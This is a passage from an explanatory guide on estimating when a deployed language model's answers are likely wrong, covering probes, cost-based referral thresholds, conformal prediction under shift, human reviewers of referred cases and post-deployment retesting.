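A probe learns from a particular set of graded inputs and may fail on others, including the unfamiliar ones it is supposed to flag. Suppose the late-fee company's new model makes the same errors as the old one, with wrong answers on 25 of the 1,120 graded emails, 24 of which have vague dates. A probe could learn to recognize only vague dates. It would flag those 24 errors, along with the 276 emails with vague dates that the model got right, and miss the remaining error. Its AUROC would be 0.85, although it couldn't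 distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones among emails with vague dates. It also wouldn't flag emails about installments with exact dates, because its training data included no errors on such emails.

In a review of earlier work, Haller and colleagues report that probes for truth often failed on new datasets and tasks, especially when the subject changed. Some carried over to tasks that required similar skills.

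Probes that Zhang and colleagues trained on Humanity's Last Exam to predict success seemed to do better, catching 90% to 100% of the models' failures on GSM8K and on AIME, a math competition. But we can't tell how well they transferred without knowing what share of solvable questions they also flagged, since a probe that predicted failure for every question would catch every failure. Probes trained on GSM8K did not transfer, because they had seen too few failures.

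A probe might transfer better if it has less to learn. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, designed one for questions about a supplied text, which is also the late-fee model's task. They imagine the same model with a perfect prompt and show that

uncertainty from lack of knowledge ≤ 2‖W‖ × ‖h* − h‖.

Here h is the real model's final activations, h* is those of the perfectly prompted model, and W is the matrix that turns activations into token scores. Nobody can compute h*, so the researchers assume that three properties account for most of the difference between h and h*: whether the model relies on the supplied text, whether it understands the text, and whether it is honest. They use a few labeled examples to find a direction in the activations for each property, then combine the three measurements into one score.

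The assumption is plausible but unproven, since the inequality doesn't specify which properties matter. Still, the score did better on new datasets than a standard neural-network probe trained on the same amount of labeled data. This may be because a rule with three inputs is less likely than one with thousands to fit accidental patterns, such as the wording of one dataset.

### How to test whether a probe transfers

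A random split into training and test examples doesn't test transfer, because both parts contain the same kinds of input. The company could use this procedure instead:

1. Sort the graded emails into kinds. Train the probe on all kinds but one, test it on the kind left out, and repeat until each kind has been left out once.
2. Set the threshold for flagging an email on the training kinds and keep it for the test. Record the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers flagged, since either figure alone can look good for a useless probe.
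3. Compute the AUROC separately within each kind. The probe that recognizes only vague dates would score 0.5 among emails with vague dates.
4. Compare the probe with simpler predictors, such as the kind of email, its length and the token probabilities. If these do as well, the company doesn't need the probe.
5. Add typos to some emails, reword others and translate a few. Run the model on the new versions and grade its answers again, because the changes may also affect which emails it gets wrong.

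The kind of email left out must contain enough errors to give a reliable estimate of the probe's catch rate. If the probe catches all eight known errors in emails about installments, its true catch rate could still be as low as 69%. The company may have to grade several hundred more of these emails to find enough errors.

If the probe does well on random splits but poorly on kinds of email left out of its training, the company can still use it for emails like those it was trained on. For other kinds, a high predicted chance of success is not evidence that the answer will be right. The company also has to retrain and retest the probe whenever it changes the model, because the same activation may mean something different in the new version.

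## Deciding when to accept, abstain or refer to a person

To use a distance, an agreement rate or a probe's output, someone has to choose a threshold and decide what the system does when the score passes it. The system can send the model's answer anyway, withhold it and ask the customer for a missing detail, or refer the question to a person. The best threshold depends on how harmful mistakes are and how much work referrals create, as well as on how reliable the score is.

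### Ten thousand questions

Suppose a company's model answers 10,000 billing questions, and 3% of them fall outside the range the company has tested. The model gets 40% of those wrong and 2% of the rest. A detector of unfamiliar inputs flags 80% of the questions outside that range and 10% of the others. The company sends every flagged question to a person.

| | Outside the tested range | Inside | Total |
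|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |
| Wrong answers | 120 | 194 | 314 |
| Flagged questions | 240 | 970 | 1,210 |
| Accepted answers | 60 | 8,730 | 8,790 |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 24 | about 175 | about 199 |

The detector catches 80% of outsiders but misses 60, and only about one in five of the questions it flags is an outsider. The error rate on accepted answers falls from 3.14% to about 2.26%. The gain is limited because most of the errors were on familiar questions. Even a perfect detector of outsiders would leave an error rate of 2%.

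The last row assumes that flags are unrelated to errors within each group, so that the model gets 40% of the missed outsiders wrong too. That may not be true, because the 60 outsiders the detector missed probably look more familiar than the 240 it caught. The error rate on accepted answers would be 1.99% if the model got all 60 right and 2.67% if it got all 60 wrong.

The share of correct flags also depends on how common outsiders are. If the company had tested the same detector on a set with 30% outsiders, 77% of the flags would have been correct. *RadCoT*, a study of a system that looks for errors in radiology reports, projects that the system's share of correct flags would fall similarly in routine use, because the test set contained many more errors than everyday reports do.

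### Choosing a threshold from costs

The idea of rejecting a case when the risk of an error outweighs the cost of rejection goes back to Chow in 1970, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026). Let p be the chance that the model is wrong, q the chance that the reviewer is wrong, W the cost of a wrong answer and R the cost of a referral. Referring the question is cheaper when

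p > R/W + q.

If a wrong answer costs the billing company $50, a referral costs $4 and reviewers never err, the company should refer any question on which the model has more than an 8% chance of being wrong. The model is wrong on 9.5% of the flagged questions, so referring them all reduces the total cost from $15,700, the cost of accepting every answer, to about $14,800. But if reviewers get 3% of the referred questions wrong, the break-even point rises to 11%, and referring the flagged questions increases the total cost to about $16,600.

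Some errors do more harm than others. *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy* set a penalty of 2 for a missed tumor, 1 for a false alarm and 0.15 for an abstention. If the model's probabilities were reliable, the best policy under these penalties would be to abstain whenever the chance of a tumor is between 7.5% and 85%. The researchers instead tried many pairs of thresholds on 287 images and looked for the pair with the lowest total penalty.

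### Error rate and coverage

Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers. To see what a score can achieve, sort graded inputs from the safest score to the riskiest, and plot the error rate on answered inputs against coverage. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* gives four points on such a curve for a model that analyzes breast cancer data. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how often the model was wrong on the cases removed since the row above:

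| Coverage | Error rate on answered cases | Error rate on the cases just removed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.3% | |
| 70% | 11.4% | 44% |
| 50% | 6.1% | 25% |
| 30% | 3.8% | 10% |

If a wrong answer is five times as bad as a referral, it makes sense to lower coverage to 50%, since the model was wrong on more than a fifth of the cases removed up to that point. If coverage were lowered further to 30%, the harm from the added referrals would outweigh the harm from the wrong answers they prevent.

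The shape of the curve depends on how well the score ranks errors. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, points out that calibration alone cannot fix a score that ranks errors badly. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), ranking answers by average token probability let a Qwen model with seven billion parameters answer only 0.9% of a set of science questions at a 10% error rate. Having the model check its own answers raised this to 46.3%. On questions about common misconceptions, the same kind of self-check made the ranking worse for two of the other models.

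A score that picks out likely errors can also greatly reduce the number of referrals needed. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* tested a medical model on 1,000 images and withheld 18 of its predictions, 12 of which were wrong. This lowered the error rate from 3.40% to 2.24%, about the same improvement as in the billing example, which needed 1,210 referrals out of 10,000. The rule still missed 22 of the 34 errors.

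A lower average error rate can also hide the errors that matter most. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a model on images whose resolution differed from that of its training images. Accuracy rose from 68% on all cases to 85% on the quarter where the model was most confident, mainly because it was good at recognizing normal images. It still missed 39% of the abnormal cases in that quarter.

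### Combining scores

Suppose the billing company also asks the model each question several times and refers those on which the answers disagree. Assume that this catches half of the errors in every group and flags 5% of the correct answers, whether or not the detector flags them too. With the same costs and perfect reviewers, the company can compare its options:

| Rule for referring | Coverage | Error rate on accepted answers | Total cost |
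|---|---|---|---|
| Never refer | 100% | 3.14% | $15,700 |
| Detector flags the question | 87.9% | 2.26% | $14,800 |
| Answers disagree | 93.6% | 1.68% | $10,400 |
| Either of the two | 82.6% | 1.20% | $11,900 |

Disagreement alone is the cheapest rule, not counting the extra computation. Adding the detector refers about 1,100 more inputs, and the model is wrong on only 5% of those. The company would still need both signals if it had to keep the error rate below 1.5%.

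With enough graded answers, a company can train a small classifier to combine several scores into one estimate of risk. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two Qwen models that choose from a list of options, such as the topic of a message. Thresholds were set for an error rate of at most 10%, and each model had 27 tests on data that differed from the training data. When the score was just the probability of the top option, the smaller model exceeded the limit in 15 tests and the larger one in 5. A learned score that also used the gap between the top two options and the number of options reduced this to 5 tests for the smaller model and 3 for the larger one.

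Adding distance from the training data made the learned score worse. Across three error limits, the number of tests that exceeded the limit rose from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one. Distance alone ranked errors with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50. The classifier had learned from two practice datasets that answers to unfamiliar inputs are likely to be wrong, which was true of some later datasets and false of others. A company could leave distance out of the risk score and use it instead to find inputs that need testing.

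Under some shifts, no confidence threshold keeps the error rate acceptably low. On two of the unfamiliar datasets, the smaller model was wrong on 30% to 60% of even its most confident 5% of decisions, so the only safe choice there is to refer every input to a person.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction uses graded cases to set a threshold with a guarantee that holds however good or bad the model is. Suppose the billing model also sorts each question into one of four departments. The company takes 99 graded questions, called calibration cases, and scores each as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct department. For n cases and an error target α, the threshold is the score in position

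⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

counting from the smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 cases and a target of 10%, that is the 90th smallest score. If it is 0.85, the system keeps every department with a probability of at least 15% for each new question.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the standard proof. If the new question comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The system keeps the correct department if the score falls in the first 90 places, so it has at least a 90% chance of keeping it. This chance is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. For any one set of 99, the true figure is typically between 87% and 93%.

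The natural rule of accepting the answer when only one department remains, and referring the question otherwise, can exceed the target error rate on accepted answers because the guarantee only covers all the sets together. Out of 1,000 questions, about 100 sets may lack the correct department. If 600 sets contain a single department and all 100 misses are among them, one accepted answer in six is wrong. In tests with a 10% target, Saeed and colleagues found average error rates of 24.5% and 12.1% on answers accepted under this rule, though the shift in the data probably contributed.

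To limit errors among accepted answers, the company can start with a strict threshold and calculate an upper bound on the error rate from the graded answers that pass. It then loosens the threshold step by step and stops before the bound exceeds the limit. At 95% confidence, a limit of 10% requires at least 29 graded answers to pass without an error, and a limit of 2% requires at least 149. Saeed and colleagues proposed thresholds using one half of their graded cases and tested them on the other half.

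A rule can stay within its error limit by refusing every input. At a 5% limit, with the full method of Saeed and colleagues, the smaller model answered none of the unfamiliar inputs and the larger one answered 1.4%. An error rate on accepted answers therefore means little without the coverage, which is the share of inputs answered.

### When new inputs differ from the calibration cases

These guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration cases. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when only the mix of question difficulty changes. They used equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions to set a single threshold meant to limit errors among accepted answers to 10%. Then they raised the share of hard questions from a third to a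 half. The error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B.

Setting a separate threshold for each level of difficulty reduced these figures to 0%, 0% and 11%. The researchers had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the problem, so they repeated the test using another model's confidence instead. The single threshold then failed in 31% to 39% of trials, while the separate thresholds failed in 2% to 7%.

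Setting reliable limits for every group at once can greatly reduce coverage. When the mix did not change, a stricter version of the method reduced Qwen3-4B's coverage from 85% to 48%. For Gemma-3-4B, whose confidence poorly predicted its errors, coverage fell from 29% to 8%.

Separate thresholds require knowing which group each new input belongs to. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, estimate this with a classifier and choose the smallest threshold t for which

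sum over groups k of λₖ × mₖ(t)/(nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Here λₖ is the estimated probability that the input belongs to group k, nₖ is the number of calibration cases in that group, and mₖ(t) is how many of them score at or below t. Suppose the company has 99 cases with exact dates and 99 with vague ones, and a threshold of 0.6 covers 95 of the first group and 70 of the second. If an input has a 90% chance of belonging to the first group, the sum is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 92.5%, which meets a 90% target. If the chances are even, the sum is only 82.5%, so the threshold must rise.

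Their second method averages the classifier's estimates over a batch, so the classifier only has to get the proportions right. The third needs no group labels and gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new input. When the researchers varied the mix of 26 kinds of image, all three methods kept coverage close to its target, although the third doesn't guarantee coverage and missed the target for some mixes. The third method also made a detector of false answers from Llama 3 8B more consistent when the mix of trivia and math questions changed. But these methods assume that every new input belongs to a group in the calibration cases, so they offer no guarantee for a kind of question the company has never graded.

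Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, studied larger changes by calibrating on one of 17 subjects and testing on another. The target was 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of the answer sets should contain the correct answer. All 16 models fell well below this on some pairs of subjects, and several did so on more than half. Giving more weight to calibration questions that resembled the new subject raised median coverage for every model but made the answer sets somewhat larger. The method needs a batch of new questions, but not their answers, and it assumes that similar questions have similar scores. It guarantees coverage of 90% minus a gap that nobody can measure without correct answers from the new subject.

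*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that guarantees about the accuracy of generated text also failed for several scoring methods when the calibration data came from a different source. Some methods that worked with one scoring model failed with another.

### What happens when the model withholds its answer

The calculations so far assume that a person handles a referred case as well as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. An AI system, which was not a language model, estimated how likely each condition was.

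Each clinician first handled three cases alone. The researchers then randomly assigned them to see all of the AI's estimates or to see "the model defers to you" in place of the ones that were probably wrong. These are the results for the conditions on which the AI was mostly wrong:

| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
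| AI estimate shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI estimate withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the estimates eliminated almost all the extra unneeded treatments, but the clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they had without the AI. They may have taken a withheld estimate as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the conditions with visible estimates may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

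The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which estimates the AI would withhold, so it withheld every wrong one and few correct ones. No real detector is that accurate. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness may have played a part. Still, the result is a good reason to measure how people perform on referred cases instead of assuming they do as well as usual.

Evidence from real clinics is harder to find. The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* describes a randomized trial with 2,164 outpatients that compared nurses alone with a chatbot that answered questions aloud, with a nurse stepping in when the system detected uncertainty. Average patient satisfaction was 3.91 in the chatbot group and 3.39 in the nurse-only group, and patients in the chatbot group had to repeat questions less often. Ratings of factual accuracy and safety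 did not differ significantly.

The system flagged 34 of the 40 answers that the researchers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be from about 70% to 94%. The trial had no group that used the chatbot without referrals, so we can't tell how much the referrals contributed. The 20 nurses also rotated between the two groups, and the analysis apparently did not account for differences between nurses.

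### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who sees only the model's answer may simply approve it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists assessed breast images alongside AI estimates, some of which were wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where they classified the image correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still chose the treatment plan that fitted the estimate. Like AI checkers, reviewers should form their own view before they see the model's answer, and record both their assessment and what they would do.

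For a question about a late fee, the reviewer should have:

- the customer's whole message, the invoices and the contract
- the reason for the referral, such as "two payment dates, and we have tested few questions like this"
- the most similar graded questions, with the model's answers and the correct ones
- a note that a withheld answer says nothing about whether the customer owes a fee
- the option to ask the customer or a colleague instead of deciding

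It also helps to tell reviewers how often the model is wrong on flagged questions. In the billing example, more than 90% of the flagged answers are right, so reviewers could easily start approving them without looking. Reviewers also need enough time, or they may have to rush. At three minutes each, 1,210 referrals take about 60 hours. If only 40 hours are available, the company can check the riskiest 800 and delay the rest, or openly accept more risk.

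### Review and retesting after deployment

Before customers see any answers, the company can run the model silently alongside its staff for a few weeks. This trial shows how many questions the system would refer and whether the staff can handle them. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends such a trial for medical AI, along with a fixed procedure for handling uncertain results.

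Once the model is in use, staff should keep reviewing a random sample of accepted answers as well as the flagged ones, since 63% of the errors in the billing example are among the accepted answers. Suppose reviewers find 115 errors among the 1,210 flagged questions and 7 in a random sample of 300 accepted answers. The sample suggests about 205 errors among all 8,790 accepted answers, so the model's overall error rate is about (115 + 205)/10,000, or 3.2%. Combining all the reviewed answers would overstate the error rate, giving 122 out of 1,510, or 8.1%, because most of those answers were flagged. The 3.2% estimate is still uncertain because the sample is small, and 7 errors in 300 are compatible with an error rate on accepted answers between about 1% and 5%.

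The log should record the kind of input, the scores, whether the system referred it, the reviewer's first judgment, the correct answer, and the versions of the model and prompt. The company can then calculate error rates for each kind of question and watch for drift. Saeed and colleagues compared the model's last 50 decisions with the usual frequency of each decision, and caught 95% to 99% of shifts in the mix that detectors based on confidence and embeddings missed.

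The company has to retest after any change to the model, the prompt or the group of users, even one that seems minor. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models on fixed questions, changing only the numerical precision of the calculations and the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. The prediction sets contained the correct answer 90.2% of the time when the settings were the same for calibration and use, but only 63.9% of the time on average when they differed. The effect varied between models and datasets, so the company can't apply a standard correction. Users of a closed model might not know when the provider changes such settings, which is a reason to rerun a fixed set of test questions regularly.

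Changing a prompt can have a similar effect. When Salem and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, the error rate on accepted answers rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold reduced it to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. Wording the prompt more formally made almost no difference. Without retesting, the company would not know whether a change to its prompt had raised the error rate.

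Moving to a new kind of question requires new graded cases. Salem and colleagues measured how many Llama-3.1-8B needed on a new set of science questions to keep errors on accepted answers within 10%:

| New graded cases | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 250 | 68% |
| 500 | 70% |

The grades also need to be accurate. When the researchers reversed a random 10% of the grades for Qwen3-4B, the error rate on accepted answers stayed low, but coverage fell from 85% to 9%. A company whose system suddenly refers almost every question to a person should therefore check its grading before assuming the model is at fault.
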